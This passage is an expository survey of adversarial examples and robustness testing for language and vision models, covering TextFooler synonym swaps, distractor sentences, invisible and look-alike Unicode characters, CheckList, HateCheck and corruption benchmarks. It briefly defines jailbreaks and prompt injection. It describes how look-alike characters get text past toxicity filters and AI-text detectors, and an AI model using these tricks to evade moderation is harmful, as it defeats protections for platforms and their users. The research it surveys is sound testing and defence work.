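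Text also has no obvious perturbation budget. Changing one letter can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "The film is now worth seeing" becomes "The film is not worth seeing", or merely misspell a word, as when "definitely" becomes "definately". The two changes are the same size if we count changed letters, much as the pineapple and the noise are the same size under the ℓ2 norm.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different texts are never indistinguishable, so they define an adversarial example by the constraints it meets. These may include keeping the original meaning, staying grammatical, changing only a limited number of characters, or showing no signs of tampering. Which constraints matter depends on the purpose of the attack. A copied essay meant to get past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar,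 while readers of a pirated book will put up with odd wording. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the correct label too, but not always. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the right answer.

The table shows the main kinds of change.

| Change | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | I'm so tired | I'm so tried |
| Synonym | I'm so tired | I'm so exhausted |
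| Rephrasing | Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami? | Is a penguin in Miami commonly found? |
| Distracting sentence | a paragraph about the quarterback John Elway | the same paragraph plus a sentence about an invented quarterback, Jeff Dean |
| Look-alike character | paypal | the same word with a Cyrillic letter in place of one "a" |
| Invisible character | fool | the same word with a space of zero width in the middle |

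### Replacing words until the label changes

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a program that swaps words for synonyms until a classifier gives a different answer. It works in a black-box setting and relies on the classifier's confidence scores. The search has four steps:

1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word in turn and measures how far the score for the correct label falls. If X is the text, Y the correct label and F the classifier's score, the influence of word w is F(Y, X) − F(Y, X without w). If the deletion already changes the label, the program adds the rise in the new label's score. It then drops function words such as "the" and "when" from the list.
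2. **Propose substitutes.** Starting with the most influential word, the program looks up as many as 50 words with similar vectors. These vectors come from a collection that places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, and Jin and colleagues required at least 0.7.
3. **Filter them.** A substitute must be the same part of speech as the original word. The program also puts it into the text and uses a separate network to turn the old and new texts into vectors. If those two vectors are not similar enough, it rejects the substitute.
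4. **Test the rest.** The program submits each remaining version to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, it returns the one closest to the original text and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word on the list.

In one case, TextFooler altered the review sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." It replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed a neural network's classification from negative to positive. The new sentence is a little stiff but still clearly negative.

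The best-known results concern BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It was trained to fill in missing words and then adapted to particular tasks. On single sentences from film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about one word in six. On full-length film reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with only 6.1% of the words changed. Much of the drop was due to the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words in the film-review sentences but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The attack also needed few queries, an average of 166 for each of these sentences.

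### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

Jin and colleagues had human judges check a sample of the altered texts. The judges gave the altered sentences the same label as the originals 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% of the time for textual entailment, a task in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They rated the altered sentences' similarity to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for textual entailment.

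Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved a sentence's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the pass mark. They thought it was wrong to ask whether sentences were "similar", because two sentences that share most of their words look similar even if they mean different things. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those from GeneticAttack, an earlier program that also swaps synonyms, averaged 2.70.

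TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT changed its label from positive to negative. A person who read only the second version might well call it negative too, so it is hard to count this as BERT's mistake. A review can stay negative while its details change, but entailment is more sensitive to such changes. Jin and colleagues give the example of "a kid is running", which follows from "a kid with red hat is running". If TextFooler replaces "kid" with "girl" in the first sentence, the result, "a girl is running", no longer follows, and a classifier is right to change its answer.

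An automatic checker also found more grammatical errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors that people almost never make. Phrases such as "a grates", with "a" before a plural, appeared 20 times in the original texts and 294 times in the altered ones. Judges shown a mixture of real and altered film-review sentences classified them correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

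Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole texts, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. They chose the two thresholds by asking people which changes kept the meaning. The average rating rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, depending on the dataset, and judges spotted the altered sentences only 58.8% of the time, but the attack's success rate against BERT fell sharply.

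| Texts | Success with TextFooler's filters | Success with stricter filters |
|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Entailment, image captions (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Entailment, mixed sources (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two percentage points, so the checker was almost entirely redundant. Removing the word-similarity filter instead brought the rate back up to between 53% and 87%. Most of TextFooler's success had therefore depended on substitutes that were not close synonyms.

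The filters had also distorted comparisons between attacks. With identical filters, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's, even though TextFooler had higher published success rates. GeneticAttack needed more than 40 times as many queries, however. A text attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the filters, as is robust accuracy for images without knowing the budget.

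A few of the surviving examples are clear BERT errors. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed the label from negative to positive. The lower success rates are not an upper bound on such errors, because the strict filters also reject harmless substitutes and the search replaces only single words. Morris and colleagues leave open how well BERT would classify careful paraphrases of whole sentences.

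### Adding a sentence that changes nothing

An attacker can avoid the problem of synonyms by adding to the original text without changing it. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) did this with SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a phrase in the paragraph. The usual score, F1, measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one, and an exact match scores 100.

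One paragraph says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a leading system correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The system then answered "Jeff Dean", although the new sentence mentions a different number and a different game.

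A program wrote the first drafts of these sentences from the questions. Given "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it swapped "ABC" for "NBC" and "domestic" for "foreign", so that the new sentence could not answer the real question. It then combined the altered question with a stock false answer of the right type, "Central Park", to produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five people each corrected the draft's grammar, and three others removed any version that was ungrammatical or contradicted the correct answer. The attack used the remaining version that produced the system's worst answer.

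Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but Jia and Liang attribute most of this to the attack picking the worst of up to five versions, which gives people more chances to make an occasional mistake. When the attack added one approved sentence at random, people scored 89.2, only 3.4 points below their original score. In the same test, one of the strongest systems lost 33 points, falling from 80.0 to 46.9. Jia and Liang read 100 of that system's failures and found only one in which the added sentence was doubtful.

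A second attack searched for ten words that would lower the score, without regard to grammar. The resulting gibberish, made largely of words from the question, lowered the average score of four systems from 75.7 to 6.7. Ten common words that did not have to appear in the question still lowered it to 46.1.

The systems treated "Champ Bowl XXXIV" as if it were "Super Bowl XXXIII", so Jia and Liang describe them as too stable rather than too sensitive. The systems were apparently matching words rather than checking whether a sentence answered the question. Similarly, the digit classifiers kept outputting 3 after the digit had become a 5. Tests that used only synonyms and typing errors would miss this problem, because a system that ignores most differences in wording would pass them.

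### Characters that look the same

Words have no invisible changes, but characters do. A computer stores text as a series of numerical codes, and a separate program draws the shapes on the screen. Different codes can produce the same picture. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used this gap to build adversarial examples that readers cannot see. They tried four methods:

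- inserting characters that have no visible shape
- replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets
- adding control codes that make the screen show characters in a different order from the stored one
- inserting extra letters, each followed by a backspace code that removes it from view

Lookalike characters, hidden characters and reordered text can disrupt a model because it processes the stored character codes rather than the text on screen. An unfamiliar character may become a general "unknown" token or make the tokenizer split a common word into rare pieces. When Boucher and colleagues replaced one "a" in "paypal" with its Cyrillic lookalike, Google Translate rendered the word in Russian as "father". When the screen showed "Send money to account 1234" but the digits were stored as 4321, the French translation used the stored order. Hidden letters and backspaces in "You are a coward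 and a fool" cut a classifier's estimate that the sentence was toxic from 96.8% to 8.2%.

The attack used trial and error to find the best places to insert such changes, keeping and recombining the more damaging versions, without access to the models' weights. With at most five changes per text, it could make an entailment classifier return a chosen label up to 80.0% of the time. The success rate was almost as high when the attack used only the classifier's labels instead of its confidence scores. Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, probably because their software discards them before the text reaches the model.

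That last result suggests a defence. Boucher and colleagues rendered each text as an image and used text-recognition software to read it back, so that the translation model received roughly what a person would see. This stopped every attack with invisible, reordered or deleted characters and most attacks with look-alike characters. It also lowered the quality score for ordinary translations by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread clean text. Since the defence worked without changing the translation model, the errors are weak evidence about the model's grasp of language, but they matter a great deal to anyone who relies on the whole system.

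*Bad Characters* concerns changes to text that readers cannot see. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports that even visibly odd look-alike characters affected people only mildly or not at all, while the performance of language models dropped sharply.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that the weakness persists in a detector of AI-written text based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The detector caught every unaltered sample and handled paraphrases well. Replacing 5% of the characters with look-alikes, or about 15 per text, let 13% of the samples through, and replacing 20% let 41% through. Replacing more than that made no difference. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that both look-alike and invisible characters passed intact through real text-message services and looked normal on Android phones and iPhones. Backspace codes are harder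 to use because most systems do not copy deleted text to the clipboard.

### Sentences on which two models disagree

All the tests so far require some assurance that the change has not altered the correct answer. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, avoid this requirement by finding inputs on which two models disagree and asking people to decide. At least one of the models must be wrong, whatever the right answer is. Reznik and colleagues generated their pictures on the same principle.

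The models in this study were language models, which assign a probability to a string of words. There were nine of them, from simple tables of how often two words occur together to neural networks such as BERT and GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. For each pair of models, a program started with a natural eight-word sentence n and replaced its words one at a time. It looked for a new sentence s that would

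minimise log p(s | A) subject to log p(s | B) ≥ log p(n | B),

where p(s | A) is the probability that model A gives to the sentence. Model A thus comes to treat the sentence as unlikely, while model B rates it at least as likely as the original. The program tried replacements from a list of 29,157 words and stopped after eight attempts in a row had brought no improvement. It then repeated the search with the two models' roles exchanged.

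One search began with the sentence "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" and changed its words to lower its probability under GPT-2 but not under a model called ELECTRA. The result was "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". When the search instead lowered the probability under ELECTRA but not under GPT-2, it produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling". A reader can easily say which of the two results is more natural, and it does not matter that neither keeps the original meaning.

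One hundred native English speakers saw pairs of sentences and chose the one they would be more likely to come across. Twelve pairs tested attention by showing a normal sentence next to a scrambled version of itself. Golan and colleagues replaced 21 people who got more than one of these wrong. They also predicted each person's choices from the majority choice of the nine others who saw the same pairs, to estimate how well any model could do given that people disagree.

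The nine models did not differ significantly on ordinary sentences paired at random. Even the table of two-word frequencies predicted people's choices quite well. The differences were clear on sentences built to make the models disagree. The three weakest models agreed with people less than half the time, and only GPT-2 was not significantly worse than the estimate based on other people. GPT-2 still made some striking errors. It gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a far higher probability than "You can reach his stories on an instant", but all ten people who saw this pair chose the second sentence.

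In the hardest comparison, people chose between a natural sentence and an altered version that the model rated at least as likely. If the model's ratings matched people's, people would choose the altered version at least half the time. For all nine models, people generally preferred the natural sentence.

The method misses mistakes that both models make, because it relies on the models disagreeing. It also requires new human judgements for every set of sentences. This experiment covered only how likely short sentences were, not what they meant. Golan and colleagues suggest extending the method to tasks such as judging reviews, where two classifiers might disagree about a well-formed text. Their results show, however, that these models still had difficulty producing well-formed sentences automatically.

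### Large language models

The systems in most of these experiments did one task each. Large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT take on almost any task that a user describes, which exposes them to other kinds of attack. Kleinberg, Mozes and colleagues (2023), in *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes*, treat these attacks separately from adversarial examples. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model produces something its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in the material that the model is working on, such as a web page. The model may understand every word in both cases. Whether it should have complied is a question of policy, which a reader cannot settle from the text alone, whereas any reader of the football paragraph can say who was 38. The technique used does not determine which kind of attack it is. Kleinberg and colleagues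 describe an experiment in which projected gradient descent altered an image so that a model followed harmful instructions it would otherwise have refused. That is a jailbreak, even though the attack changed pixels rather than words. An insult that gets past a toxicity filter because of a few Cyrillic letters is an adversarial example, since the filter has misclassified it.

Early tests of ChatGPT gave mixed results. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found it more robust to altered text than earlier models, though far from perfect, and another in which changes to characters, words and sentences often made it answer questions wrongly. In their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) still listed typing errors, rephrased instructions, irrelevant information and the order of multiple-choice options among the things that can change a model's answer.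 They attributed much of this to shortcuts learned in training, such as relying on word overlap or on where the answer usually appears. Jia and Liang found similar faults in much smaller systems.

*Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024) tested toxicity detectors on toxic and harmless text before and after disguising it in various ways. The detectors were commercial moderation services from Google and OpenAI, several specialised classifiers, and two general models, ChatGPT and Llama 3. All of them did worse on the disguised text, by 10 to 45 percentage points depending on the detector and the disguise. OpenAI's moderation service was right only 50.77% of the time on text with look-alike characters, about the same as guessing.

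*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash handle everyday changes to text. The models labelled 50 chat messages as positive, negative or neutral and answered 50 yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning. Building on CheckList, an earlier collection of behavioural tests, the researchers altered each input in a set way and checked whether the answer changed or stayed the same as it should. For example, "I'm so tired" should still be labelled negative when it becomes "I'm so tried", or when "Not sure how it was like before but now" is added in front. The experiments found a variety of errors. However, with only 50 items per task, a single answer moves the pass rate by two percentage points, and neither model is among the strongest of 2026.

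Testers need to choose the expected answers as carefully as the altered texts. In one test by Racharak and colleagues, a negation is added and the answer should reverse or adjust accordingly. Their example changes "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami?" But "not uncommon" means roughly "common", so the right answer is still no. A test that strictly required a reversal would fail a model that answered correctly.

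## Adversarial examples as functional tests

A functional test checks whether a system does its job on inputs it ought to handle. The tester supplies an input and compares the system's output with the expected output, without looking inside the system. Software engineers also call this black-box testing, though it involves no attacker.

The comparison requires a test oracle, which is a way to determine the correct output. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) describes the "oracle problem", in which no oracle exists or building one is practically impossible. In *Datamorphic Testing*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out that machine-learning systems are especially prone to this problem because nobody can write a precise specification for them. For example, "Identify the person in the picture" does not specify who is in a new picture. Companies often pay people to label test inputs, but people can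 label only a limited number, and a model in use will receive inputs that nobody has labeled.

### Testing without the right answer

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), which was not about machine learning, described a way to find bugs in a program without knowing the correct output. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two points on a large map of two-way roads. It returns a distance of 34 from c to a, which would take far too long to check by hand. But the distance from a to c must be the same, so if the program returns a different number for the return journey, it has a bug.

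The rule that connects the two outputs is a metamorphic relation. It states how the output should respond when the input changes in a particular way, which may mean that it should not respond at all. For a classifier f, one such relation is

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every label-preserving change δ.

An adversarial example in the narrow sense violates this relation. The search for one also starts from an input that the program handled correctly, as Chen and colleagues recommend. They thought testers wasted such successes. In one of their examples, a faulty program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 for the number 25 and correctly reports that it is in sixth place. When asked for the neighbouring numbers 18 and 40, the same program reports that neither is in the list.

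A violation proves only that at least one of the two outputs is wrong. In most adversarial tests the original image has a label, so the tester knows the second output is the wrong one. Passing proves even less, since a classifier that labeled every image "cat" would never violate the relation. Testers therefore also need tests in which the correct output changes.

If a model ought to handle a photograph with a faint speckle or a review with a typing error, checking that it does so is a functional test in the plain sense of the term. Some writers would not call this functional testing. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) counts correctness as a functional requirement but classes robustness as non-functional, along with speed and fairness. It follows a software-engineering glossary that defines robustness as working correctly with invalid inputs or under stressful conditions. The speckled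 photograph and the mistyped review, however, are still valid inputs.

### CheckList and HateCheck

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned these ideas into CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. The tester draws up a grid with rows for the abilities the task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and columns for three types of test.

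A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers. Testers can produce hundreds of these inputs from a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", which yields "I didn't love the food". An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not change the answer. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations and work on unlabelled text, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on ordinary tweets sent to airlines.

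They tried CheckList on three commercial services that rate text as positive, negative or neutral. The table gives the share of test cases that each service failed in November 2019. Results in April 2020 were similar.

| Type of test | Example | Expected answer | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor." | positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
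| Minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | positive or neutral | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Invariance | swap two neighbouring letters, as in "thakns" | no change | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Invariance | replace one place name with another, such as "Cuba" with "Canada" | no change | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Directional expectation | add "You are lame." to a tweet | no more positive than before | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

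The invariance tests were lenient. A service failed only if its answer changed and its probability also moved by more than 0.1. The tests also did not search for the most damaging typing error or place name, whereas TextFooler searches for the most damaging synonym.

Some of these problems did not show up in ordinary test scores. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BERT and RoBERTa, which were right on 91.5% and 93.9%, respectively, of the standard test sentences that contained a negation. Yet BERT failed 84.8% of the cases like the one about the awful plane, and RoBERTa failed 95.4% of those in which a neutral statement should stay neutral after a negation, such as "This aircraft is not private." Neither model had seen neutral examples in training, which partly explains the second result. The team behind Microsoft's service already had its own tests for negation, but in about five hours with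 CheckList it found many bugs it had not known about.

CheckList is a general method, while *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a full set of tests for hate speech detection. Röttger and colleagues first interviewed 21 people from 16 organisations that monitor online hate or support its targets. Several complained that moderation systems punish people who quote a hateful message to condemn it. From the interviews and earlier research, Röttger and colleagues listed 59 things a detector should be able to do, then kept 29 for which they could write short messages with clear answers. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

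Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hateful messages, each test covering one form of expression, such as threats, slurs or deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain harmless messages that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". Five trained annotators judged every message. Röttger and colleagues removed the 22 messages on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all others made from the same templates, leaving 3,728 messages.

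It was essential to include harmless messages as well as hateful ones, because a service could look excellent on one kind and do badly on the other. Perspective, a moderation service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, caught 89.5% of the hateful messages but wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones. It correctly classified only 3.8% of harmless messages such as "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja, a rival service, classified 96.2% of those correctly, but only because it flagged almost nothing. It caught just 9.0% of the hateful messages.

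Röttger and colleagues warn against reading much into a pass, which rules out only one particular weakness. In *Checking HateCheck* (2022), Luz de Araujo and Roth showed that a pass can be misleading. They trained BERT on part of HateCheck, and it then did much better on the remaining messages, and even on tests it had not seen if it had seen related ones. When they held back a whole group of related tests, such as all those on negation, BERT did not improve on that group. It also became worse at detecting hate speech in ordinary tweets. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the design to ten languages and adapts the misspellings to Arabic and Chinese script.

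### Altered photographs

Zhu and colleagues tested face-recognition systems by adding glasses or make-up to a portrait or changing the hair. The person stays the same, so the system should still recognise them. Whether a change makes a fair test depends on what the system is used for. Automated passport gates require people to take off anything that obscures the face, so a gate does not have to recognise somebody in sunglasses.

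The best-known tests of this kind are corruption benchmarks, which apply a fixed list of everyday defects to a large set of photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include the grainy noise of dim light, motion blur, frost on the lens, fog and heavy file compression. Researchers don't tailor the corruptions to the model and are supposed to keep them out of its training.

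Hendrycks and Dietterich found that image classifiers had improved less than their scores on clean photographs suggested. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, made 55% as many errors as the older AlexNet on clean photographs but 77% as many on corrupted ones, averaged over the corruptions. The number of extra errors caused by corruption had hardly declined. They also made a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, from short sequences in which a photograph changes gradually, for example by sliding across the frame one pixel at a time or slowly brightening. It measures how often the predicted label changes from one frame to the next. The prediction should stay the same, which is again a metamorphic relation, so the score doesn't require correct labels.

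Testers can thus choose altered inputs in three ways. They can draw them at random, design them by hand, or use an optimiser such as projected gradient descent to look for the worst one. The failure rates mean different things. With random or hand-designed changes c, the tester estimates an average,

the probability that f(c(x)) = y, over images x and changes c,

whereas an optimiser is used to estimate a worst case,

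the probability over images x that f(x + δ) = y for every δ within the budget.

An average measures how often the model fails, but only for the mix of changes the tester chose. ImageNet-C gives fog and frost equal weight, regardless of the weather where the camera will be used. It also leaves out rotated pictures and objects that partly hide one another, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out. A worst-case test doesn't depend on such a mix, and its search can find failures that no designer thought of. But it doesn't measure how often those failures would occur, and a weak search will miss them.

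### From a failure to a missing ability

People who treat adversarial examples as functional tests usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. The change leaves the correct answer as it was.
2. A model that was competent at the task would therefore keep its answer.
3. This model changes its answer.
4. So this model is not competent at the task.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the kind of change. It is mostly safe to assume for small perturbations of photographs, but it was often false for TextFooler's synonyms. The third premise is an observation. However, a chatbot may give different answers to the same question, so a tester has to repeat the original question to know that the change caused the different answer.

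The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is too strong as it stands. A competent accountant occasionally adds up a column wrongly, but does not fail again and again in the same way. Google's service failed on more than half of the sentences like "The food is not poor," which is good evidence that it could not handle this sort of negation. Failing on one such sentence in fifty would have been much weaker evidence.

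Adversarial perturbations are extremely rare among all changes of the same size to a given photograph, so random noise seldom produces one. Yet Szegedy and colleagues found one for every image they tried. That is too regular to be a series of slips, and it suggests that the network sorts pictures by a different rule from the one people use, even though the two rules nearly always agree. The network may still be competent in the everyday sense of usually getting ordinary pictures right, so the fourth step follows only if "competent" means having learned the right rule.

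Someone who just wants a working product may not care about the rule. If nobody is attacking the system, a perturbation that only an optimiser can find might never occur in use, and fixing the model's failure on it would waste money.

### Rare errors and random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the errors an optimiser finds and the errors a network makes in random noise are part of the same phenomenon, and that the network's error rate in noise predicts how far away the nearest adversarial error is.

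The simplest case is a linear classifier, whose border between two labels is flat. Suppose an image lies at a distance d from the border, measured in the ℓ2 norm. Now add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Most of the noise moves the image parallel to the border, where it does no harm. Only the part that points straight at the border matters, and that part is itself normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The image crosses the border when this part exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, the error rate is

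μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

Ford and colleagues consider a model with a 1% error rate in noise with σ = 0.1. By the formula, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54 from the original. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy, even though the model classifies 99% of noisy copies correctly. So a model that fails on 1% of noisy copies probably has an adversarial example close to the clean image.

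Neural networks do not have flat borders, so Ford and colleagues measured how far the networks depart from the formula. For each test image, they found the noise level that made a network wrong 1% of the time, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell close to the line the formula predicts. In one example, they added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and the network called 0.1% of the noisy copies a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. The fit was not perfect, since a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

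They also apply a theorem that makes no assumption about the shape of the border. If a model is wrong on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Training can raise this limit only by reducing the error rate in noise. The theorem covers distances from the noisy copies, so the evidence about the clean image comes from the measurements.

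Training on adversarial examples made networks better at classifying noisy pictures, and training on noisy pictures gave them some resistance to adversarial examples. Hendrycks and Dietterich had similarly found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence attackers had already learned to bypass, still made a network's labels considerably more stable under ordinary changes.

This only partly answers the objection, because the formula also shows when an adversarial example is harmless. If the nearest error stays at a distance of 0.23 but the noise is halved to σ = 0.05, the predicted error rate drops from one in a hundred to about two in a million. A factory camera under steady lighting may never produce the adversarial image. The distance to the nearest error still gives the camera's owner a rough idea of how much noise the system can tolerate.

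Resistance to small perturbations also does not carry over to every ordinary defect. At the most severe loss of contrast, a CIFAR-10 network trained against adversarial examples classified 55.3% of pictures correctly, compared with 85.7% for a network with ordinary training. Ford and colleagues found a network for handwritten digits that resisted small perturbations but did no better in noise. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* cites evidence that networks can cope with random noise and still be open to attack.

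An ordinary change, such as saving a picture as a compressed JPEG, can also cause errors, even though it need not look like noise or come from an optimiser. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on heavily noisy pictures and got 57% accuracy. On the published copies of the same test, which were compressed JPEGs, the network got 10%. It labelled one picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence after. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

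### Tests of current models

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, have similar trouble with ordinary image processing. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models with openly available weights on multiple-choice questions about pictures, after altering the pictures in 49 ways at a total of 133 settings. How bad a picture looked was a poor predictor of how far the models' scores fell. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, severe darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while mild "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels as frosted glass would, lowered them by 8.1. The most harmful changes, which resampled or warped the picture, lowered scores by up to 34 points.

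Two of the results may overstate the model's errors. Turning pictures upside down lowered the score more than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions did at their highest severity, and inverting the colours lowered it by 10.1 points. The expected answers stayed the same in every setting, but turning a picture upside down can change what is above the table, and inverting its colours can change the colour of the car. The model may therefore have been marked wrong for correct answers to questions about position or colour.

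Saxena and colleagues also gave the models the questions without the pictures. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of academic questions, one small model scored 31.5% with the pictures and 24.4% without them. No change to the pictures lowered its score by more than 7.4 points, but the pictures had raised it by only 7.1 points. A model that barely uses the images will look robust to any change in them. Overall accuracy is no substitute for such tests either. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

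The strongest models of late 2026 rarely fail simple tests, so testers have to look harder for weaknesses. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote questions that seem trivial, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong in four tries and at least three out of four people got it right. They wrote four close variants of each question by changing names, the order of clauses or details of the picture, and later dropped one variant. The final test has 136 families of four questions, 544 in all. A variant may have a different answer from the original, so the families work more like CheckList's minimum functionality tests than its invariance tests.

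Eighteen models answered each question six times. The top five were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it answered each of a family's four questions four times. This score is strict because one wrong answer in six tries at a question leaves only a one-in-three chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct. The top five averaged 85.8% on this score, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

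Some decline is inevitable when sixteen answers all have to be right. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time. The top models did much better because their errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right on only some tries.

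Kelly and colleagues conclude from these results that when leading models fail, they seldom lack the underlying ability and more often fail to apply it consistently. A model that could not count objects, for example, should fail most of the questions in a counting family. But among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four questions, and failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in the same family.

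In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions combined. A general inability to handle spatial relations would have caused more errors on the other three, and random errors would not have fallen on the same question for 15 models. Something about that question must have been hard for all 15, although a reviewer had checked that it was unambiguous and followed the same logic as the others.

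The 86% does not show below-human performance. Individual people, working without calculators or other tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right, even after Kelly and colleagues had dropped the ones people found hard. Nobody measured how often a person would get sixteen answers in a row right. The scores also do not show how often models fail in everyday use, because questions were kept only if some model had failed them.

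Models and people differ more clearly in the kinds of error they make than in their total scores. People were most accurate on the questions about pictures and least accurate on mathematics and symbols, while the reverse was true of the models. Another AI model attributed 73% of the wrong answers to misperceiving an image, most often to misjudging a position or direction or to miscounting. More reasoning time raised the sixteen-answer score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

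## How vision-language models are misled through their image encoders

Extra reasoning time helped Gemini 4 Carbon only a little on questions about pictures. One possible reason is that in the usual design of vision-language models, the part that reasons never receives the picture itself. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) describes this design. An image encoder turns the pixels into vectors, and a connector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then combines them with the user's question and writes an answer.

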